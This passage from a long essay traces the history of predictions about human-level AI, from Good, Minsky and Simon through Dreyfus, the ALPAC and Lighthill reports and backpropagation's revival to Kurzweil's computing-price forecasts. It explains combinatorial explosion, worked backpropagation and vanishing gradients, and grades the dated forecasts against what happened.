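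Good also guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted an explosion of machine-made science in 1978. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved about fifteen years later in eleven years, though he did not describe quite the same machine each time. He gave error bars and changed his mind, and few of his contemporaries did either.

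In 1967, two years before *Perceptrons* appeared, Minsky wrote that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The forecast was wrong, even allowing for the word "substantially". A computer beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, but no computer could yet hold an ordinary conversation.

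Minsky may not have made the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in Life magazine as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years", or by 1978 at the latest. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later said that Darrach had made up the quotation.

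Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust Darrach's article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Bertram Raphael, who worked on it, said the team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for Darrach. A historian of the field wrote that Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

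Minsky's own version is hard to confirm. He recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so is from 1981. It seems best to leave the Life quotation out of any tally. (Four to four hundred years is no use for a tally either, since it could hardly fail.)

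### Why small successes misled

The programs that impressed Simon worked mainly by search. A chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on until it runs out of time. It then scores each final position and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move.

The trouble is how fast the list grows. If each player has b legal moves at every turn, looking d turns ahead means examining bᵈ lines of play. In chess b is about 30. For a computer that examines a million lines a second, which no machine in 1957 could approach, the search takes this long:

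| Turns ahead | Lines of play | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | 7.6 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

If players have 30 choices at each turn, a game in which each side makes forty moves has 30⁸⁰ possible lines, a number with 119 digits. A computer a thousand times faster could search only two turns further, one for each player.

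Programmers reduced the work with methods such as alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a line of play once it is clear that one player would never allow it. In the best case, this cuts the ten-turn search from 590 trillion lines to about 49 million. Even then, the total still grows exponentially, with an effective 5.5 or so moves per turn instead of 30.

A demonstration on a small problem was therefore a poor guide to how much work remained. Looking eight turns ahead took 810,000 times as much computing as looking four ahead, although a program that could look four ahead seemed halfway there.

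In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, called this "combinatorial explosion" the natural enemy of the AI researcher. He thought the remedy was knowledge, and he illustrated it with an example from McCarthy. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. A program that tries arrangements one by one has far too many to check, and more still on a larger board. But the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. Anyone who notices this can tell without searching that the task is impossible.

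Michie's practical example was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structures of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one ether, 11,428,365 structures fitted its chemical formula. Rules of chemistry and a mass spectrum reduced these to 22,366, and a further measurement left one. But people had to supply the rules, and Michie admitted that the ability to generalise from experience was the least understood part of intelligence.

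The history of computer chess qualifies Kurzweil's argument about simulators. A computer in 1957 could already simulate chess exactly and decide who had won, but it lacked enough speed, or a way to learn from its games which moves to ignore. Having an exact simulator may help explain why computers mastered chess before driving, but Simon could not have used it to predict whether mastering chess would take ten years or forty.

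Early researchers also misjudged which tasks were hard. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, the organisers hoped that ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, find this hope less foolish than it now looks, because the organisers had a record of simplifying hard problems until a machine could handle them, and computers were already doing mathematics that only very able people could do. The organisers had no strong reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder.

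In 1973 Michie explained the mistake by comparing two journeys. The Apollo computer guided a spacecraft to the Moon and back, and simple equations described everything it had to deal with. A robot sent to the tobacconist would find its trip much harder because the stairs might be blocked, the front door might be locked, and other people would be moving about. Michie wrote that everyone is a grandmaster at such errands after a lifetime of practice, so nobody notices how hard they are. Kurzweil later ranked fields by a similar distinction between problems that simple equations can describe and less predictable ones.

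### Dreyfus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known contemporary case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In one branch of AI after another, he saw an early success followed by grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He thought the cause was that people recognise objects by processes they are unaware of and use context to interpret ambiguous sentences, while a program sorting through cases by explicit rules could do neither.

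Dreyfus was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that good chess programs were still a long way off. Armstrong and colleagues also credit his reasoning, particularly on ambiguity, and all the more because he had no background in AI. Muehlhauser had expected to side with the researchers who dismissed Dreyfus, but after reading the paper he concluded that it was largely correct and that AI researchers had barely answered it.

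Dreyfus went wrong when he moved from criticizing existing programs to claiming a limit on what computers could do. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", that nothing could be done at that time directly towards building intelligent machines, and that such machines would in the long run have to be "non-digital". Armstrong and colleagues point out that by 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages well enough to follow, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

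Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that he was careless with words and often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running the symbolic school's kind of program. Dreyfus did better on that reading, because the systems that eventually coped with ambiguity learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules, though they still ran on digital computers. A funder who believed his diagnosis in 1965 would have saved some money, but would have stopped too soon if they had also believed his conclusion.

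### The ALPAC and Lighthill reports

Funders first lost patience with machine translation, one of the projects that Simon had listed in Pittsburgh. The US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, studied how much translation the government needed and how well people and machines supplied it. It found machines slower, less accurate and more expensive than people. In 1966 it reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". According to the textbook by Russell and Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

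Michie called language "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" and blamed the failures on the assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject. He borrowed an example from the programmer Terry Winograd, in which councilmen refused some women a permit to demonstrate because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. "They" means the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second, and French uses different pronouns for the two. A translator has to know something about councils and revolutions to choose between them. ALPAC was right about the immediate prospects for machine translation, but its finding was little evidence of what machines could do after several decades.

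Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the work into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines for industry. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain. Category B, the building of robots and general problem-solving programs, was supposed to connect the two. He thought A and C were worth pursuing, although both had achieved less than promised. He found little of value in B and gave the combinatorial explosion as a main reason.

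Many AI researchers regarded the part that Lighthill wanted to drop as their whole subject. They believed they could study problems and ways of solving them in general, without tying every project to automation or brain research. Michie and McCarthy argued with Lighthill in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in June 1973. The two sides agreed that the main obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, which Michie had already identified that February. They disagreed about whether programs could be given enough knowledge to control it. DENDRAL was good evidence that they could in a narrow field. Nobody had comparable evidence for a general one, so Lighthill's doubts were reasonable, but the British government responded drastically, ending support for AI research at all but two universities, according to Russell and Norvig.

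Historians often call what followed the first AI winter, a period when funding and confidence fell sharply. The name dates from 1984, when researchers used it to warn of another such period. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, also cut its AI spending around this time, after Congress required it to fund work with a military purpose. But Muehlhauser found that historians disagree about how severe the winter was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, dates the start of a boom to 1975, because useful applications kept money coming from government and industry. The loss of confidence is easier to establish. By the mid-1970s most researchers no longer thought they might soon build human-level AI, and many had turned to programs for narrow expert tasks.

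### How many researchers shared the optimism

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organisers, was more cautious than Simon and Minsky. In 1961 he said that efforts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success". Two years later he wrote that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He also expected, roughly correctly, that neural networks would produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two without a breakthrough in the study of the brain.

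At the 1961 discussion, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, the computer that had simulated Rosenblatt's perceptron, could read printed letters faster than a person if properly programmed. Pierce, five years before the ALPAC report, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A Samsung phone from 2015 is almost three million times as fast as a 704.

The best numbers come from a poll in 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, which Michie published. It asked how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, gives the answers of the 63 who replied to that question:

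| Years until adult human level | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

Nearly three-quarters chose fifty years or more. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, which was much closer to what happened than any date from Simon or Minsky. But the options were coarse, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* suggests that people who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about the method, including whether Michie ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

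The poll's timing matters more than any of this, because by 1972 the respondents had seen ALPAC's verdict and the missed deadline for chess. We therefore cannot infer from the poll what they would have said in 1960. It does show that famous quotations are a poor sample of opinion. AI Impacts counted only eleven other known predictions from before 1980, while this poll alone had 63 answers. Muehlhauser adds that most early papers gave no dates, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to publish any.

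He still puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and he tried to estimate whether he would have believed it at the time. He thinks he might well have if he had read for fewer than fifteen hours and talked mostly to optimists. With more than forty hours of reading, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He concedes that he knows how the next fifty years turned out and cannot tell how the arguments would have struck him without that knowledge.

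## Backpropagation and the second loss of confidence, 1986–2011

Rosenblatt, Widrow and Rosen had all failed to find an efficient way to train a network's inner layer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published a solution in 1986, in a four-page *Nature* paper titled *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They replaced the perceptron's on-or-off units with smooth ones, so that a computer could calculate how a small change to any weight would affect the error. They called the method backpropagation, and they called the inner units "hidden" because the task does not specify what they should do.

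### Working backwards from the error

A smooth unit adds up its weighted inputs and subtracts its threshold, as a perceptron unit does, but then puts the total z through the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The slope of the curve is σ(1 − σ), so a program can work it out from the unit's output alone.

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. The input x is 1. The weight v into the hidden unit is 0 and the weight w from there to the output unit is 1. The thresholds are 0 and 0.5. The hidden unit's total is 0, so its output h is 0.5. The output unit's total is 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its output y is also 0.5. If the right answer t is 1, the error, defined as ½(y − t)², is 0.125. Backpropagation now works from the error towards the input:

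1. The error changes with y at the rate y − t = −0.5.
2. y changes with the output unit's total at the rate y(1 − y) = 0.25. The error therefore changes with that total at the rate −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125.
3. The total changes with w at the rate h = 0.5, so the error changes with w at the rate −0.0625.
4. The total changes with h at the rate w = 1, h changes with the hidden unit's own total at the rate h(1 − h) = 0.25, and that total changes with v at the rate x = 1. The error therefore changes with v at the rate −0.125 × 1 × 0.25 × 1 = −0.03125.

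Multiplying rates along a path like this is the chain rule of calculus. Both rates are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. With a step size of 1, w rises to 1.0625 and v to 0.03125, and the output moves from 0.5 to about 0.51. A training program repeats this thousands of times. Where a hidden unit feeds several others, the program adds the rates from each path. Rosenblatt had chosen at random which inner units to correct. This calculation finds exactly how fast the error changes with each weight, and takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once more.

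Several people had found the method earlier. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the underlying calculation in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors in long computations. Paul Werbos developed it for fitting models in his 1974 Harvard thesis and later applied it to neural networks. Rumelhart and his co-authors cited neither, apparently unaware of their work, but credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with independently discovering variants around 1985. Their own contribution was to show that the hidden units learned something useful.

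### Exclusive-or

A network with two hidden units can compute exclusive-or, which a single unit cannot do. In a version where each unit is either on or off, both inputs feed both hidden units with weights of 1. One hidden unit has a threshold of 1, so it computes "or". The other has a threshold of 2, so it computes "and". The output unit has a threshold of 1 and receives the "or" unit with a weight of 1 and the "and" unit with a weight of −1.

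| Inputs | "Or" unit | "And" unit | Output unit's total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With backpropagation, a network could find such weights from examples. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer account by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, reported training networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, with two failures. In one successful run, the network took 558 passes through the four examples to reach a solution nobody had designed, in which a single hidden unit came on only when both inputs were off.

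In the failures, the output stuck at 0.5 for two of the four inputs, and more training did not help. The network had reached a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although a better setting exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues had met poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and they found that a few extra connections opened ways around them. (Other researchers soon showed that the method could be extremely sensitive to its starting weights, so it was less dependable than this suggests.)

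They also trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts about how people in two invented families were related, and it got the other four right. One hidden unit came to encode a person's generation and another the branch of the family, although the input represented each person only by an arbitrary unit of their own. This was impressive generalisation from 100 examples, but the task covered only 24 people.

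### Speech, zip codes and a van

The best-known demonstration of the revival was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, showed the network seven letters at a time and trained it to name the sound of the middle one. It had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights. Early in training it babbled, but after ten passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, listeners could understand it. After fifty passes it got 95 percent of the sounds right, but on 439 words of new text it got 78 percent. If its errors were independent, it would pronounce fewer than a third of new five-sound words perfectly. Sejnowski later trained a network on 18,000 dictionary words, and it got 92 percent of the sounds right in words it had not seen, so a shortage of examples had caused much of the earlier error on new words.

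Handwriting recognition was the commercial success of neural networks. In 1989 Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Low IQ Computing* listed reading handwritten zip codes as something the Postal Service hoped to do one day. That year LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network on 7,291 digits from real envelopes, and it misread about 5 percent of new ones. LeCun had the network apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, which largely solved Rosenblatt's problem of recognizing a shape after it moves to another part of the retina. By the late 1990s later versions of this network were reading millions of bank cheques a day.

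Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the project most relevant to Kurzweil's argument, a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a van using camera images and laser range readings. Collecting pictures of real roads in every light and position would have been difficult, so Pomerleau wrote a program to generate simulated ones. After half an hour of training on 1,200 of these pictures, the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through campus woods at half a metre a second. His colleagues had spent many months programming a system of similar ability by hand.

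Pomerleau then gave up the simulator. A network trained on gently curving artificial roads performed poorly at a sharp real bend, an early case of what engineers now call the sim-to-real gap. He also judged that a program able to draw multi-lane roads would be too complex to be practical. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how he instead trained the network on a human driver's steering. A good driver never demonstrates how to recover from drifting off course, so Pomerleau's software shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 more, each with a corrected steering direction. About fifty camera images, gathered in five minutes, were enough for one type of road. The van then drove itself at up to 20 miles an hour, its top speed. VisionBib's *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC* lists later highway runs in light traffic at 55 miles an hour.

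Fifty real images and their shifted copies make 750 examples, so not every task requires Kurzweil's billion. This task was narrow, which helped. Pomerleau trained a separate network for each kind of road, and none of them could handle difficult intersections.

### The DARPA study

In 1987 DARPA asked for a national assessment of neural networks and put Widrow in charge. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), his panels reviewed 77 applications and found four in use. One assessed loan applicants, one monitored a light-bulb production line, and one recognised a hundred spoken words. The fourth, perhaps the most successful commercially, was the telephone-line device based on Widrow's 1960 rule. It had only one neuron, so it did not use backpropagation.

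Widrow's team also forecast that within five or six years, new technology would store ten billion connections and process a trillion per second. Computers in 1988 could process about ten million a second, compared with a billion for a fly's nervous system. In 1994 the world's fastest supercomputer performed about 170 billion arithmetic operations a second. Each connection needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so even that machine had less than a tenth of the predicted speed. Google's cat-detecting network of 2012 had just over a billion connections, still well short of the ten billion predicted.

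The forecast did assume a well-funded programme. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reported a recommendation of $400 million over eight years. In November 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), DARPA announced $33 million over 17 months, about half the recommended annual rate. Doubling the money would probably not have made up a tenfold shortfall against the forecast.

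Widrow's team was too cautious about what neural networks would eventually be good for. They expected networks to fill a niche alongside conventional programs and the symbolic school's hand-written rules, and thought networks were highly unlikely to replace either. But *Military Funding* quotes Jasper Lupo, who had commissioned the study, as saying that "the future of machine intelligence is not AI", by which he meant symbolic AI. He turned out to be closer to right, though only after more than twenty years. The team's most accurate prediction for the 1990s was that, without better hardware, the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

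### Why adding layers did not help

Rosenblatt had told the young Kurzweil that more layers would make a perceptron smarter. Researchers could now train networks with more layers, but adding more than a few usually didn't help.

In the worked example, the signal was multiplied by a weight and by a sigmoid's slope as it passed back through the hidden unit. That slope is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the output is 0.5. With weights of about 1, the signal therefore shrinks to a quarter or less at every layer, and after ten layers to at most 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth. As a result, the last layers learn while the first hardly move from their random starting values. Larger weights don't reliably fix this, because they tend to push units towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is much smaller (about 0.01 at an output of 0.99). If the product of weight and slope exceeds 1 at each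 layer, the signal grows out of control instead.

Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed these vanishing and exploding gradients in his 1991 diploma thesis. He studied networks that feed their output back into themselves at each time step, so ten steps amount to ten layers. The thesis was in German and few people read it, but Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 1994.

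Kurzweil has given two explanations of the limit. In the 2017 talk, he blamed local minima and said that mathematicians, some of them at Google, had solved the problem five or six years earlier. At MIT a few months later, he blamed the vanishing or exploding gradient. Research supports the second explanation. At a local minimum the error must rise in every direction, which is less likely in a network with millions of weights and therefore millions of directions. In 2014 Yann Dauphin, Bengio and others found that where the error was still high, the flat places in their networks were mostly saddle points, where the error can still fall in some directions. Local minima exist, as the two exclusive-or failures proved, but they do not explain why ten layers are so much harder to train than three.

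Kurzweil's 2017 version has other problems. He put the difference between a dog and a cat "at level 15", but a network with eight layers of weights was distinguishing breeds of dog in 2012. Vanishing gradients were also only part of the obstacle. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland used ordinary backpropagation to train a network with five hidden layers of S-shaped units, and it set a record on a standard test of handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.35 percent. They credited the large number of units, graphics processors and a large supply of artificially distorted digits. The old method could therefore train networks of some depth, given enough computing and examples. The distorted digits were synthetic data, which counts in favour of Kurzweil's argument about examples.

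### Out of fashion

Without that computing power, other methods looked better than neural networks. Vladimir Vapnik, a colleague of LeCun's at Bell Labs, developed the support vector machine in the early 1990s. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap, the γ of the perceptron proof. It can also draw curved boundaries by comparing examples with one another. Its training has no poor local minima, so the result does not depend on the starting weights, and it works well with a few thousand examples, which was what most researchers had. By 2002 a support vector machine had an error rate of 0.56 percent on the same digits test, lower than the rates of LeCun's 1998 networks.

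The standard tool for speech recognition was the hidden Markov model, which treats a sound as a chain of states with probabilities of moving between them. Kurzweil had used it in his speech products in the 1980s. Neural networks, meanwhile, were slow to train. A NETtalk-style network with 10,000 weights learned from about two letters a second on a VAX minicomputer.

Two forecasts from this period are easier to grade than most because they were bets. In March 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed LeCun's department, bet Vapnik a dinner that by March 2000 people would have a quantitative theory of why big networks trained on large data sets work well. Vapnik bet another dinner that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use networks essentially like those of 1995. Jackel lost because nobody had the theory by March 2000, and Vapnik lost because LeCun, who had witnessed the bets, was still using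 such networks in 2005.

LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, kept working on networks, with support from a Canadian research institute from 2004. In 2007 Bengio and LeCun predicted that shallow methods would be inadequate for tasks such as vision and language, which would need deep networks. They based part of their case on the parity problem from *Perceptrons*. A common form of support vector machine needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ stored examples to solve parity for d inputs, which is more than half a million for twenty inputs, while a layered network can do it with a few dozen units. Parity is an artificial problem, and they could not prove that seeing or reading resembles it. They gave no date for their prediction, but it proved right for vision within about five years.

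### What made depth workable

Hinton and two colleagues revived interest in neural networks in 2006 by training a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data before applying backpropagation to the whole network. Researchers later found that they could usually skip the layer-by-layer training if they had plenty of labelled examples and made some simpler changes.

One fix was to choose the starting weights more carefully. If a unit adds up 100 independent inputs with random weights of typical size 1, its total is typically ten times as large as one input. With weights of typical size 0.1, the total is typically about as large as one input. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Bengio worked out a compromise that keeps signals steady both forwards and backwards.

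Another fix was to replace the sigmoid. A rectified linear unit outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 for any positive total. Ten such slopes multiply to 1 instead of a millionth. Glorot, Bengio and Antoine Bordes showed in 2011 that deep networks of these units trained well without Hinton's preliminary step. Graphics processors, built to draw video games, cut training times from months to days by performing thousands of multiplications at once.

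In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that very deep networks still trained poorly. A plain 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one even on the training examples, although they had checked that its gradients were not vanishing. They fixed this with residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output F(x), so the block only has to learn a correction. The slope of x + F(x) is 1 plus the slope of F, and the 1 lets the error signal pass directly back through the block. They used these connections to train a 152-layer network. The hundred-layer networks that Kurzweil praised in 2017 had therefore been practical for about two years, not five or six.

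## Kurzweil's dated forecasts and how they were graded, 1990–2026

In 1999, when neural networks were out of fashion and nobody could train deep ones reliably, Kurzweil settled on 2029 as his date for human-level AI. He calculated his dates from the price of computing, which he expected to keep falling whatever engineers invented next, and did not try to guess how researchers would solve the training problem.

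### From a price curve to a date

Kurzweil based his law of accelerating returns on a graph he made in 1981. It showed how many calculations per second a dollar could buy, adjusted for inflation, from the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census up to 1980. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved slightly upwards. Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017 that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression showed up on the graph.

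Kurzweil's explanation is that engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so each advance speeds up the one after it. When a technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, engineers have a strong reason to develop a replacement. He restricts the law to information technology, and complains in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) about critics who ask what happened to the eight-bladed razor.

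In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he got from the curve to a date in three steps:

1. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, and each connection performs about 200 calculations per second. That makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
2. In 1997, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips performed about 2 × 10⁹.
3. If that number doubles every year, 23 doublings multiply it by about 8 million, which brings it close to the brain's figure in 2020.

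If the brain performs B calculations per second, an affordable computer performs C, and computing per dollar doubles every T years, a computer at the same price will match the brain's rate in T × log₂(B/C) years.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, had made a similar calculation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, but he estimated the brain's speed from the retina. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ calculations per second. Moravec judged that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much computation, or 10¹³ calculations per second.

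| Forecast | Brain's speed | Machine | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | 2010 | A $5 million one reached it in 2003 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 computer | 2030 | A $700 graphics card reached it in 2017 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Top supercomputer | 2009 | IBM's Sequoia reached it in 2012 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $4,000 device (about $6,000 in 2019 money) | 2019 | About 300 times too slow |

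The last entry assumes that the buyer spent the $6,000 on five graphics cards. Future and Cosmos (2019), a sceptical blog, compared the forecast with an Apple desktop costing over $10,000 and found the computer about a thousand times too slow. The five cards would have been only about forty times too slow when using the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use.

Moravec was too late and Kurzweil too early, mostly because they disagreed about the brain's computing power. Their estimates differ by a factor of 2,000, but that is only eleven doublings, so even an error that large moves the predicted date by little more than a decade. The method does not account for software, and a graphics card that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2017 could not think.

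Kurzweil reached 2045, his date for the Singularity, by extending the same curve. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by 2045. A trillion dollars, roughly what he thought the world would spend on computing in a year, would buy 10³⁵. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, come to 10²⁶, so one year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all humanity.

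### Two checks on the growth rate

Kurzweil's favourite illustration is the Human Genome Project. After seven years it had sequenced 1 percent of the genome, and critics concluded that the project would take 700 years. Kurzweil thought it was nearly finished, because the amount sequenced was doubling every year and 1 percent is seven doublings from 100 percent.

The arithmetic is right, since doubling 1 percent seven times gives 128 percent. The project began in 1990 and finished in 2003, about as he says. But its organisers had not extrapolated in a straight line. Their original plan allowed fifteen years, with most of the sequencing at the end. They also sped up by buying many more machines, especially after a private company, Celera, entered the race in 1998. The example shows that straight-line extrapolation can be badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence for a natural law of yearly doubling.

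The price of sequencing has also fallen unevenly. It dropped nearly a thousandfold between 2007 and 2011, when new machines arrived, and less than tenfold over the next six years.

The other check is on the price of computing. Kurzweil told the Council that information technology halves in price every year. But in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. That is about 13.45 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months, a figure he also gives in the book. Yearly halving would have multiplied computing per dollar by 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, which is 23 times the increase he reports.

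An example from the Council talk doesn't fit yearly halving either. He said that a $75 smartphone contained a trillion dollars' worth of computing at 1960 prices and a billion dollars' worth at 1980 prices. Those figures imply that computing per dollar doubled every 24 months from 1960 to 1980 and every 19 months from then until 2017. The doubling time does seem to have shortened, as he claims, but not to a year.

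At one doubling every 16 months rather than every 12, the 23 doublings in Kurzweil's 1999 calculation take almost 31 years instead of 23, so the crossing moves from 2020 to about 2028. The 2045 calculation is off by much more, because it assumed that growth would keep speeding up. In 2023, $1,000 bought graphics hardware that performed about 5 × 10¹³ calculations per second. Sixteen-month doubling would raise that to about 5 × 10¹⁸ by 2045, about one twenty-millionth of the 10²⁶ he needed. Kurzweil has kept the date, but in his 2024 book he predicts a millionfold expansion of intelligence instead of the billionfold one he used to predict.

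### Copying the brain to get the software

Computers would also need software, which Kurzweil expected to get by copying the brain. According to AI Impacts, he argued in 2005 that databases of brain scans were doubling in size about once a year and that working models of brain regions followed closely behind the data. He concluded that by the end of the 2020s engineers would have both the hardware and the software "to fully emulate human intelligence".

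Kurzweil's argument is weakest at the step from data to models. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a tiny worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but by 2005, when Kurzweil made this argument, nobody had turned it into a working simulation. A wiring diagram does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. The maps have also grown more slowly than he expected. The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, appeared in 2024. Measured crudely by neuron count, the largest complete map doubled in size about every four years.

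Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, was even more optimistic. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said it was possible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years". In 2015 his Blue Brain Project published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. Nobody had simulated one by 2019, when his deadline passed.

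By then Markram had persuaded the European Union to back the idea. The Human Brain Project began in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking its narrow aims and its management. The project replaced its leadership and turned towards building shared tools. It ended in September 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, computers with brain-like circuits and simulations of parts of the brain. These are useful, but they are not the simulation Markram had promised. Neuroscientists did not know enough about the brain to specify what that simulation should contain, so the smaller budget cannot explain most of the gap.

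The AI systems that now hold convincing conversations learned from text, not from brain scans. If Kurzweil's date turns out right, it will be largely because computing became cheap, and brain scanning will have contributed very little. In the 2024 book he still compares deep learning to the neocortex, but he now cites language models as evidence that his 2029 forecast is on schedule.

### What he forecast for 2029, and what the experts said

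Kurzweil later said that his 1990 book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, predicted a machine would pass the Turing test between the early 2020s and the late 2030s. In a 1999 book, he kept the same test but narrowed the date to 2029.

Kurzweil considers the Turing test a test of the full range of human intelligence. He also thinks a machine will have to play dumb to pass, because solving every mathematics problem instantly would give it away. But he sometimes defines human-level AI more broadly. In March 2026, РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* described his human-level AI as a machine that can do any job a person can, better and faster, and treated the Turing test as only the beginning. A machine could pass the Turing test long before it could do every job.

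Kurzweil likes to contrast his unchanged date with the experts' shifting one. He says his 1999 forecast alarmed people and that Stanford held a conference about it. In 2017 he told the Council that the consensus among experts at the conference was "hundreds of years" and that a quarter of them thought what he predicted would never happen. In 2026, РИА Новости quoted him as recalling that a thousand people agreed it would happen but thought it would take a hundred years.

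He probably means a public symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Stanford in April 2000, which asked whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Nobody seems to have published a count of opinions from it. That leaves Kurzweil's memory as the evidence, and his memory for dates is loose. (He usually places his visits to Minsky and Rosenblatt in 1962, but the 2024 book has them in 1964.)

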